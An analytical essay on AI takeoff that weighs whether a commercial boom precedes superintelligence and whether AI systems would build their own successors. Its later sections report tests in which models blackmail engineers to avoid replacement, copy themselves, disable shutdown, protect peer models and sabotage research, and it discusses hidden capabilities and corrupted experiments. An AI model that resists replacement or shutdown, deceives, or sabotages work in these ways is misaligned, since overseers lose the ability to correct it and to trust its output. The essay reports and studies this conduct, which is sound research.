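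The remaining route to superintelligence is through the commercial economy itself. Many AI systems, each no more capable than a person, could form a network of automated companies, like Critch's production web, that solved problems no single member could. Human groups benefit from their members' differences, so researchers don't yet know how much a group of near-identical models gains from working together. If the gain is large, the commercial systems may together become the superintelligence, much as Alexander imagined, rather than being replaced by a separate successor, and no developer would have to decide to build it.

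## Whether the economy changes before superintelligence arrives

A commercial stage can happen only if firms have time to adopt AI systems before anything stronger appears.

### Takeoff length minus diffusion lag

Suppose takeoff lasts *L* years, from the first broadly capable AI system to superintelligence, and wide adoption takes *D* years from the same starting point. The commercial stage then lasts *L* − *D* years. If *D* is larger than *L*, superintelligence arrives before wide adoption and there is no commercial stage.

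If firms take five years to adopt the first commercial AI systems, a ten-year takeoff leaves five years in which those systems are widely used before superintelligence arrives. That is long enough for a government to pass laws and for hospital staff to forget how they worked without AI. A two-year takeoff would end three years before firms had finished adopting the first systems. Tom Davidson's median estimate of about three years would also be too short for firms to finish.

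People disagree about when to start counting. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). A five-year lag would end in 2031 if it began then, or in 2027 if it began with ChatGPT in late 2022. The start date matters only to someone who guesses *D* as a round number of years. If the two end dates are fixed, moving the start changes *L* and *D* by the same amount, so the commercial stage stays the same length.

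Adoption is also gradual. If firms adopted AI at a constant pace over five years, they would be 40 per cent done when a two-year takeoff ended, and probably less in practice, because adoption tends to start slowly. The pace also varies by industry. A software company might need one year and a hospital ten, so in a two-year takeoff the software company would rely on commercial AI for a year, while the hospital would still be running trials. A country could therefore have a commercial stage in programming and finance but none in medicine or construction.

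### Christiano's case for a boom first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligence. He called this a slow takeoff and defined it as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists past doublings. One took the first millennium, another took the 40 years up to 1900, and the quickest took the 15 years up to 1975. A four-year doubling would be almost four times as fast as the quickest of these.

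He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so the worse version comes first. A system slightly worse than a superintelligence could still do most jobs and much scientific research, so it would change the economy almost as much, and growth would speed up before the superintelligence existed.

In a published transcript of their dispute over the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Christiano argues that if a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, someone could have raised half that sum six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it. That investor would have collected six months of enormous profits. The weaker system would never exist only if everyone with money overlooked this opportunity.

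Christiano also expects the diffusion lag to shrink. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so the time needed should fall gradually as systems improve. A firm might need five years to rebuild its work around a chatbot, but only one to take on an AI system that learned the job as a new employee does. If so, even a fairly short takeoff could include a commercial stage.

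Paul Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten).

### When steady progress counts as fast

AI could improve steadily for years and still fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may be too small a share of the economy to affect total output until it is close to transforming the economy. In a reply to the post, a reader calculates how quickly AI would have to grow for this to happen.

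If AI can do any work a person can, total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output, *A*, multiplies by *g* each year. Total output doubles within a year once *A* reaches 100/(*g* − 2), because 100 + *gA* then equals 2(100 + *A*). The remaining question is how much total output grew in the four years before that.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 100) | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
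|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200 | 2.9-fold |
| 3-fold | 100 | 2.0-fold |
| 4-fold | 50 | 1.5-fold |
| 8-fold | 17 | 1.2-fold |

The dividing line is AI growth of about threefold a year. Below that rate, total output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and the takeoff counts as slow. Above it, the first one-year doubling comes without a four-year doubling before it, even though AI's growth rate has not changed.

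The leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If AI output kept growing at that pace until it was a large part of the economy, Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as fast. Growth will probably slow, since industries grow more slowly as they get bigger and run short of customers, power and chips. Revenue is also only a rough guide to output, because it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. Still, the calculation shows that a four-year doubling requires AI growth to be both smooth and slow enough for the change to show up in the rest of the economy.

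### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky expects world economic growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI system abruptly kills everyone. He accepts that one can always find a weaker precursor to a technology in hindsight, but argues that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology may have less than 10 per cent of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

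His most practical reply is that regulation would slow AI's effect on the economy. He notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that nearly all the remaining delay comes from trials and approval, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Governments could raise output a great deal now by allowing more migration and house-building, but they don't. Flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and foreign hiring in place, because few of them are about language. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky sees a serious possibility that AI will kill everyone before self-driving cars are on general sale. Rules and habits keep *D* long whatever the technology can do, but a dangerous AI system would act without waiting for approval.

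Yudkowsky also argues that some effects have thresholds, and gives the example of a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. In a reactor of almost identical design, where each generation is 1.001 times as large, they grow to about 22 billion. Similarly, an AI system might be an ordinary product because it is slightly too weak to sustain its own improvement, and its successor might be strong enough to do so.

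Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest over the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky pointed out that their brains are built much alike, yet only humans build spaceships, which suggests that a small change in design can have a huge effect. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, so it left easy improvements unmade. AI companies are always looking for useful improvements and should find them one by one. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it finally sets one up, but few companies make that mistake.

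Yudkowsky answered that human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but could also design nuclear plants. Some designs must therefore generalise very widely, and a developer might come across one before weaker systems had spread through the economy. Christiano's reply seems a good reason not to treat the chimpanzee case as a forecast, but it doesn't rule out such a design.

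Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that an AI system might hide what it can do. Alexander illustrates this with a system that has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to spend a year appearing weaker than it is. Its developers then have less to sell during that year, so economic growth understates AI progress until the danger appears all at once. The example works only if the system already wants to destroy humanity, can plan a year ahead and can fool every test, which is a lot to assume of a system that is not yet strong enough to act.

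Events since 2021 favour Christiano's view that weaker versions reach the market. Companies have sold one generation of models after another, and each has earned more than the last. Yudkowsky expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything on sale, but the unreleased models that METR learned about at Anthropic had finished training only weeks or months earlier. Yudkowsky has been closer to right so far on regulation and slow adoption. Neither man's view of thresholds has had a real test, since no AI system yet improves itself without people. A commercial boom also would not settle what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky was willing to imagine AI doubling world output over four years, but he thought everyone would still die at the end of that period.

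### Output as a measure of takeoff

Daniel Kokotajlo objects that Christiano's test should not rely on total output, because people could pass the point of no return before growth accelerates. He argues that growth is an effect of AI capabilities, and that using it to forecast them is like using past temperatures to predict how much fuel people will burn.

He lists several ways the two could separate. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI systems secret and off the market, so sales would not reflect how far the technology had advanced. AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer agree on how to handle the next systems. Or research tools might improve so quickly that by the time one invention had raised growth, laboratories had already made several stronger ones, including one too dangerous to control. In that case people would see the boom,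 but it would come too late to serve as a warning.

The historical pattern behind the test may also have an exception. Kokotajlo examined, for the research group AI Impacts, whether output had ever doubled quickly without a slower doubling first. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, appears to be such a case, though records from that time are sparse.

Output is also a poor measure of any technology that transforms only part of an economy. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always buy them in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, a basket that cost $100 now costs $55. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over $50. Measured output less than doubles in both cases, although AI's half is a thousand times cheaper in the second than in the first. Growth could therefore be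 low in an economy with very capable AI if people still had to combine its products with scarce land, care or electricity.

A comment on *Heretical thoughts on AI* points out that evidence of AI having little economic effect counts against a slow takeoff with economic consequences. It isn't evidence that progress will come in a sudden jump, because AI could also improve slowly with few consequences.

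For the two-stage sequence, Kokotajlo's objection is right about power but less damaging to Christiano's main claim. Companies could depend heavily on AI while output grew at 3 per cent, so the decisions that firms and governments have handed over to AI, as well as growth, help show whether a commercial stage has begun. But a doubling of output in four years would be strong evidence that it had, because output could hardly grow that fast without AI doing much of the work.

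### Which changes come first

In *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three possible orders of events. In one, a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Superintelligence then appears in a world much like today's. In another, a "turbocharged economy", AI systems take on larger and larger tasks across many industries before the intelligence explosion begins. People learn by trial and error to manage AI systems with roughly human-level ability, many workers lose their jobs, and some owners become trillionaires.

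In the sequence that Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it does much else. People stop thinking of it as a separate tool, as they did with search engines, and it increasingly determines what they see and trust. If it is accurate, governments could enter the later stages understanding their situation better than anyone does now, but if it is inaccurate, it could badly mislead them.

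Forethought doubts that the explosion will be silent. Current systems seem nearly capable of driving large changes, and technologies rarely improve in big jumps. People can also adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. About a billion people used chatbots weekly within roughly three years of ChatGPT's launch, and smartphones went from rare to common in less than a decade. Some tools reach people who never chose to adopt them, as spam filters did when email providers built them in. Others need only a few direct users. If journalists consulted an automated forecaster, all their readers would rely on it indirectly, as they do on weather satellites.

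So *D* depends on the kind of change. Influence over decisions could spread within months through assistants that people already use, while robots and new factories could take a decade. A three-year takeoff might leave time for "epistemics first" but not for a turbocharged economy. Forethought leans towards "epistemics first", though it is more confident that the order matters than that this order is right.

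Epoch AI argued for roughly the turbocharged order in its essay "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D". Research and development (R&D) is a small part of the economy, at about 3.5 per cent of output in the United States. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubled the productivity of all research and that this raised economic growth by one percentage point a year. If AI instead did a fifth of all other work at negligible cost, and the people it freed found equally useful jobs, output would rise by about a quarter. The faster growth from research would take more than 20 years to produce the same gain.

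Another argument is that the economy will change before anyone fully automates research, because research takes many skills besides reasoning. A researcher also has to plan, persuade colleagues, repair equipment and notice when a result looks wrong. An AI system that could do the whole job could probably do most other office jobs too, and companies would already have started using weaker versions of it in those jobs.

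The argument about value is convincing for society as a whole, but an AI company deciding what to do first cares about its own position. AI research is the work it understands best and can automate without waiting for customers or regulators. This work also happens mostly on computers and often gives clear results within hours, unlike nursing or plumbing. A company might therefore automate AI research early even if nearly all the eventual value lay elsewhere. The intelligence explosion could then begin while the larger gains were still years away.

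### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a long lag between advances in AI and their widespread use in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the adoption of those products, which happens only as fast as people and organisations change. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

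Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because the machines still stood in rows around a central shaft. Productivity rose only after owners redesigned their buildings, gave each machine its own motor and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and airlines need evidence of reliability that they can gather only through cautious use.

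Economists have found that technologies of this kind can even reduce output at first. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring. Firms buy the new equipment and go through the disruption early, but receive most of the benefit later. Weak productivity figures in the first years of AI are therefore to be expected whether the technology turns out to be ordinary or revolutionary.

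Electricity is an imperfect guide to how fast AI will spread. Electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings, while anyone with an internet connection can use an AI system, and a sufficiently capable one could help redesign the business adopting it. But it can't make a regulator approve a drug sooner or a court accept its signature. AI will probably spread through hospitals at about the pace electricity did, and much faster through software firms.

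A long lag is also less reassuring than many people think. If diffusion takes 40 years and research reaches superintelligence in five, superintelligence arrives in an economy that AI has barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion because they think research is slow too. In their view, developers learn much of what they need from real use, so slow adoption also slows AI progress. That is plausible for robots and medical systems, but less plausible for mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers without anyone having to adopt the system first.

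### Companies that aim straight at superintelligence

Some companies plan to skip the commercial stage. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 to build a superintelligence without selling anything first. The joint announcement *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) still described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory whose only product would be a safe superintelligence. Nvidia, the chipmaker, invested in SSI and agreed to supply hardware that would increase its computing power tenfold.

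SSI had kept to its plan until then. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration, although investors valued it at about $32 billion. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, expected a first language model within days. SSI's stated aim had not changed by October, and Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, published that month, described a product from a rival laboratory, Thinking Machines Lab, but none from SSI.

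Many other new laboratories put research first. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 that researchers had founded over a two-year period, with $23 billion in combined funding. At most ten of them (fewer than 35 per cent) had released anything commercial. Their aims vary, though, and some that have no product after a year or two may still plan to release one.

OpenAI's history suggests that such plans may not last. It began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory, started selling access to its models in 2020 and now has one of the largest AI businesses. Its founders had not planned on that business, but they needed far more computing power than donors would pay for.

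SSI may face the same problem. Singh puts its total funding at about $8 billion, less than half of what Anthropic earned from customers in the third quarter of 2026. With so much less money, SSI would need better ideas to reach superintelligence first, and Exame reports that Sutskever is counting on having them. He thinks progress now depends more on new ideas than on more data and chips. SSI still depends on the commercial stage it means to skip. Nvidia can afford to invest in SSI because other companies buy Nvidia's chips to serve customers, and Globes expects SSI to spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors.

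A company that refuses to sell weaker systems can't prevent a commercial stage, because its competitors still sell theirs. But it could end that stage early if it built superintelligence while hospitals and banks were still adopting the competitors' products. Those customers would have no experience with the new system or anything like it.

### What 2025 and 2026 showed

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, many of them from a panel he had joined in August 2025. He found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Forecasters with the best records on world politics underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

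| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person takes | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
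| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Top forecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4 per cent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 per cent |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. He had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

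AI 2027 describes an aggressive takeoff, yet it had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But Todd cites an estimate that events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in that scenario. Of his own forecasts, only the one for revenue may prove too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

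Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and it has had none. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania finds this puzzling. He accepts that people in the AI industry were right about how quickly the technology would improve, and asks where the growth and job losses are.

Some simple arithmetic resolves most of the puzzle. If AI helps with 5.7 per cent of work tasks and cuts the time each takes by a third, it saves about 1.9 per cent of working hours. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, that is roughly 0.6 per cent a year, which ordinary swings in productivity could easily hide. AI revenue is also small compared with the economy. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning is about a thousandth of world output. Even if that revenue quadrupled every year, it would take about four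 and a half years to reach half of current world output.

The forecasting errors were also uneven, which matters for *L* − *D*. Test scores ran years ahead of expectations, but the use of AI at work was only about 1.4 times what forecasters expected. This suggests that takeoff may be shorter than people thought in 2025, while the diffusion lag has shrunk much less. Test scores measure tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate how close superintelligence is. The share of work tasks can skew *L* − *D* the other way by exaggerating adoption, because it counts a task as AI-assisted even when a person does most of it.

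If the share of tasks done with AI's help doubled every year from 5.7 per cent, it would pass half in early 2029. If it doubled every two years, it would pass half in 2032. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if the researcher came a year late, it would arrive around early 2029, when, at the faster rate, people would be using AI's help in half of their work but would not necessarily have handed over any of it.

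## Whether AI systems would build what replaces them

An automated AI researcher could have a reason not to build its successor. People worry about superintelligence because it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and be too capable to stop. An AI system with its own goals would face the same risk if its developers asked it to design a stronger successor, which might have different goals and would be better at achieving them. If AI systems reasoned this way and could act on it, the intelligence explosion might stall just as they took over the research.

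The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled an AI system that limits its own power for this reason. The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, made a broader argument and drew a forecast from it. Here, words such as "want" and "fear" mean only that a system acts as if it had these attitudes, whether or not it feels anything.

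### An AI that leaves the power seeker switched off

Gans starts with the "jungle economy" of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which nobody has property rights and anyone can take everything that weaker people hold. He adds an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, Bostrom's example of a harmless goal with terrible results. The system begins with no strength but can spend resources to gain some.

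As an invented example, suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest, whose strength is 1. The system uses 40*s*² units to reach strength *s*. Each increase in strength then brings in more than it uses, so the system goes all the way to 1, takes all 100 units and has 60 left. If reaching strength *s* uses 100*s*² units instead, the system stops at 0.5, having taken 50 units and used 25. In the model, a catastrophe therefore requires each increase in strength, all the way to 1, to bring in more than it uses.

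Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI system can improve only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and to gain strength it must switch on a power seeker, a system that specialises in gaining strength. The power seeker would have different interests from its maker, would want more resources than its maker holds and would be strong enough to take what its maker has. A paperclip maker deciding whether to switch on a power seeker therefore faces the same problem as a person deciding whether to switch on a dangerous paperclip maker. The power seeker would keep all the resources for itself and no paperclips would get made, so the paperclip maker leaves it off, stays weak and has to trade for its metal.

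Gans concludes that the existence of such a system cannot make people worse off. This is too strong even within the model, since a worker can lose a job when an employer freely chooses to trade with an AI system instead. The paperclip maker also refrains only from switching on specialists in gaining power. It still switches on research specialists, because Gans assumes that they cannot take anything from it. A real system that was very good at research could probably turn its discoveries into power, so the two kinds of specialist may not be distinct.

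He raises two objections himself. The first is that an AI system might be able to specify a successor's goals more exactly than a person could. He doubts this would help, because a power seeker that was never quite sure it had finished its job would keep gathering power. The second is that an AI system might improve itself directly, remaining one continuous system committed to its old goals. He leaves open whether that is possible, but if it is, the threat of catastrophe returns.

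### Why copying a goal may not be enough

Salib considers both assumptions debatable and does not rely on them. He instead uses three premises from the usual case for AI risk: a system of any ability could have almost any goal, most goals give a capable system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown, and it is hard to give an AI system the goal its makers intend. These premises apply whether the maker is a person or an AI system. His argument also requires that aligning a successor be roughly as hard for an AI system as it is for people, and he spends much of the paper defending this claim.

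If the incumbent takes the obvious shortcut of copying its own goal into the successor, the two may end up competing. Suppose training rewarded the incumbent for each paperclip it made. A successor with the same rule would get credit only for the paperclips it made itself, so the two would compete for metal and the stronger one would win. The incumbent could avoid this by connecting both systems to a single shared score.

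Even if an AI system and its successor were trained on the same score, they might not share values, because a system may not care about the score it was trained on. Training also rewards anything that usually goes along with the intended goal, and the system may come to value that instead. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI system for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training. When the researchers gave the system twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Similarly, a system trained to make paperclips might come to value bending wire, while its successor discovers that casting is faster and comes to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the incumbent would still regard it as a failure. To pass on its values,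 the incumbent would have to locate them among billions of parameters, which human researchers cannot yet do.

An incumbent could improve itself in safer ways than training a successor, such as running on faster chips or making a million exact copies of itself. Salib replies that copies would compete if each cared about its own output, and that a mind running much faster might behave differently. Both replies are weaker in this case, because the incumbent could delete each copy when its task was done, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change its goals. However, extra copies help research considerably, so a system that refused to train a successor could still bring one closer.

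Salib's forecast depends on the order in which AI systems become able to improve AI, recognise the danger of doing so, and align the result. A system that can align its successor has no reason to fear it and goes ahead, and one that can improve AI but has not noticed the danger goes ahead until it does. Salib expects the easiest ability to come first. Nearly everyone can understand the danger, a few people can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment, so AI systems should recognise the danger before they can improve AI. Progress should then level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", while the systems work on alignment. People would have a fair chance of solving alignment before the systems did.

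There is no sign of such a plateau so far. AI agents already do much of the work on new models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. This shows that AI systems can do a lot of the research without first becoming systems that pursue their own goals and have a choice, though it doesn't refute a forecast about systems of that kind. Salib allows for something similar in a footnote warning that people might use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI.

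Salib also considers whether AI systems that opposed improvement would still build successors because they distrusted one another. He thinks they might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and at first there would be very few of them. They might even hold back human researchers by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. Salib presents this as a way AI systems might save humanity from superintelligence. But developers would then be relying on systems that secretly ruin their experiments, and those systems could ruin safety research just as easily.

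### When a successor is worth the risk

Suppose remaining the most capable system is worth 1 to an incumbent AI. An aligned successor is worth 1.5, because it would pursue the same goals more effectively, and a misaligned one is worth 0. If alignment succeeds with probability *p*, building a successor has an expected value of 1.5*p*. This exceeds 1 only if *p* is above about two-thirds, so an incumbent with a 50% chance of success should not build one.

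Now suppose that a rival is also building a successor, which will displace the incumbent with probability *q* and leave it with nothing unless the incumbent builds its own first. The incumbent then compares 1.5*p* with 1 − *q*, so the threshold falls to (1 − *q*)/1.5.

| Chance that a rival's successor displaces the incumbent | Value of not building | Chance of alignment needed to make building pay |
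|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

If an incumbent has a 50 per cent chance of being displaced, it should build even if it will probably fail to align the result. It faces the same pressure as the two firms in the earlier example that both drop human approval. That pressure weakens if building first gives only partial protection. If building first only halves the rival's chance, from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold is 0.44.

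An incumbent AI system could also wait before building its successor. Suppose its chance of success is 0.5 now and would be 0.8 after another year of alignment research. Success is worth 1.5, and failure or displacement by a rival is worth 0. With no rival, waiting a year is worth 1.2, never building 1 and building now 0.75, so the incumbent waits, much as Salib predicts. If a rival has a 50 per cent chance of displacing it during that year, waiting is worth only 0.6, so the incumbent builds at once.

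The calculation assumes that the incumbent has a position to lose, but most commercial systems hold one only briefly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by November. If a system expects its developer to retire it within months whatever it does, *q* is close to 1 and the threshold is close to 0. The system would gain almost nothing by declining to help, unless it could stop everyone else too. Even slight influence over the next model would be worth having. During a commercial stage, an AI system with lasting goals would therefore have more reason to shape its successor than to prevent it.

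### Orders, short-lived goals and unnoticed dangers

Developers can also tell a system to help build its successor regardless of its preferences. If it openly refused, the company could retrain it or give the job to another model, and the developers would at least know that something was wrong. Deliberately poor work would be harder to deal with. OpenAI's agents still fail to finish about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people give them, so occasional deliberate failures would be difficult to pick out.

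A system might also have no goals that extend past its replacement. One whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing when its developer retires it next month. But companies have some reason to build systems with longer-lasting goals, because an agent that runs a customer's business for a year needs to keep the same aim throughout.

A system may also fail to recognize that it is helping to build its replacement. Research breaks down into small jobs, and an agent may fix a memory error in training code without considering what the code will produce. Salib found that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI system might fear another, but a model that can explain an argument when asked may never apply it to its own work.

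### Whether alignment is easier for an AI

Even a cautious incumbent with no rival might build its successor if AI systems could align their successors more easily than people can align AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, defended this possibility in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, developers fail to align a system called Agent-4, but Agent-4 succeeds in aligning its successor, Agent-5, to itself. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why alignment should be so much easier for an AI than for people.

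Lifland's main answer was that Agent-4 could put in much more effort than human researchers. He thinks it could give the problem at least a thousand times as much thought, after adjusting for quality. If Hanson's square-root rule applied to alignment research, that much extra effort would make it progress about 32 times as fast. Three decades of work would then fit into a year, but only if the incumbent could tell whether it had succeeded. The extra effort would help less if the successor could hide its goals from every test.

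The incumbent may also have an easier task than human developers, who try to produce a system with goals that no AI system has had before. The incumbent only needs to reproduce goals that training has already produced once, and using a similar network and similar training might be enough. Salib's example of bending and casting is a good reply to this, since a more capable system finds new ways to earn rewards and may come to value them. Another difficulty, which Filan pointed out in the AXRP interview, is that some goals refer to whoever holds them. If Agent-4 wants power for itself, a faithful copy of that goal makes Agent-5 want power for Agent-5 rather than for Agent-4.

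Gradual change might also help. Someone who became slightly more intelligent each week could check each time that they still cared about the same things, and an AI system that changed itself in small stages might do the same. But Filan assumed that developers usually start from scratch when they train a larger network, which leaves no continuous system to do the checking. Lifland was not sure that the point applied to his own scenario and said he was most confident about the effort.

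No AI system has tried to align a much stronger one, so these arguments have not been tested directly. Researchers have run simpler tests of how current models behave when told that they will be replaced.

### Models that expect to be replaced

In Anthropic's best-known test, from 2025, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's email. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the model learned from the messages that another model would soon replace it and that the employee responsible was having an affair. It could accept the replacement, but in 96 per cent of cases it threatened to reveal the affair. Models from other companies also used blackmail. The researchers' report, quoted in Fortune (2025), said that they had deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers better alternatives.

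Anthropic has since trained its models not to do this, and every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to its *Teaching Claude why*. The company thinks most of the problem came from pretraining and that its safety training, then mostly ordinary conversations, did too little to correct it. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding the reasons for behaving well reduced it to 3 per cent.

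Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail in tests after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar ones. This supports the view that developers can overcome a system's reluctance to be replaced, at least in situations they think to test. Anthropic accepts that its audits cannot yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own.

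Other early results depended heavily on the instructions. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), a review of such tests, describes one in which OpenAI's o1 model had a strong goal and found messages about its coming replacement. The model tried to copy itself and interfere with the new model about 2 per cent of the time. In another test, OpenAI's o3 stopped a shutdown program from working in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Some apparent self-preservation may therefore be a model trying to finish its task under unclear orders.

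*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) looked for inconsistent answers instead of asking models about self-preservation directly. The researchers showed a model the test scores of an existing system and a slightly better candidate, then asked whether to upgrade. The model answered once in the role of the existing system and once as the candidate. If it judged only by the scores, it would give the same answer both times. The researchers counted how often it chose to keep the existing system when playing that role but replace it when playing the candidate.

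Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models playing the existing system often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role. Even when the researchers described the existing system as more likely to write malicious code, the six models they tested reversed themselves in 31 to 78 per cent of cases.

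Part of this could be role-play, as when a lawyer argues for whoever hired them. The reversals were most common when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, a gap small enough that a reasonable manager might decide either way. A low score is not always a good sign. When Migliarini and colleagues used the names and published scores of real models, Sonnet 4.5 usually agreed to be replaced by whichever model they offered, including some with worse scores.

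The models' choices depended on the kind of successor. One reasoning model's reversal rate fell from 33 to 17 per cent when the researchers called the candidate a fine-tuned version of the existing system, and rose to 39 per cent when they mentioned a competitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 per cent, although Claude had the better scores. If that pattern holds in real use, commercial systems might help with their own company's next model but advise customers against switching to a rival's. The reasoning model's reversal rate also fell to 20 per cent when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, so tests of this kind may make models look more cooperative than they are.

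Models sometimes protect other models too. In *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That*, Toback (2026) describes a test in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server that held another AI model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model in the study acted to protect itself and others, including by introducing errors, disabling shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere. This somewhat supports Salib's idea that AI systems might resist together. But a system that protects any AI model it encounters would presumably also protect its successor, which is not what his argument predicts.

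### Models that train and judge other models

AI companies increasingly use one model to grade the examples that train another, which gives the grader some influence over its successors. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders would misuse this influence. It used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order either to help with a system for monitoring citizens or to take part in experiments meant to distress AI models. The grader had to label each transcript compliant or non-compliant, and the correct label was always non-compliant.

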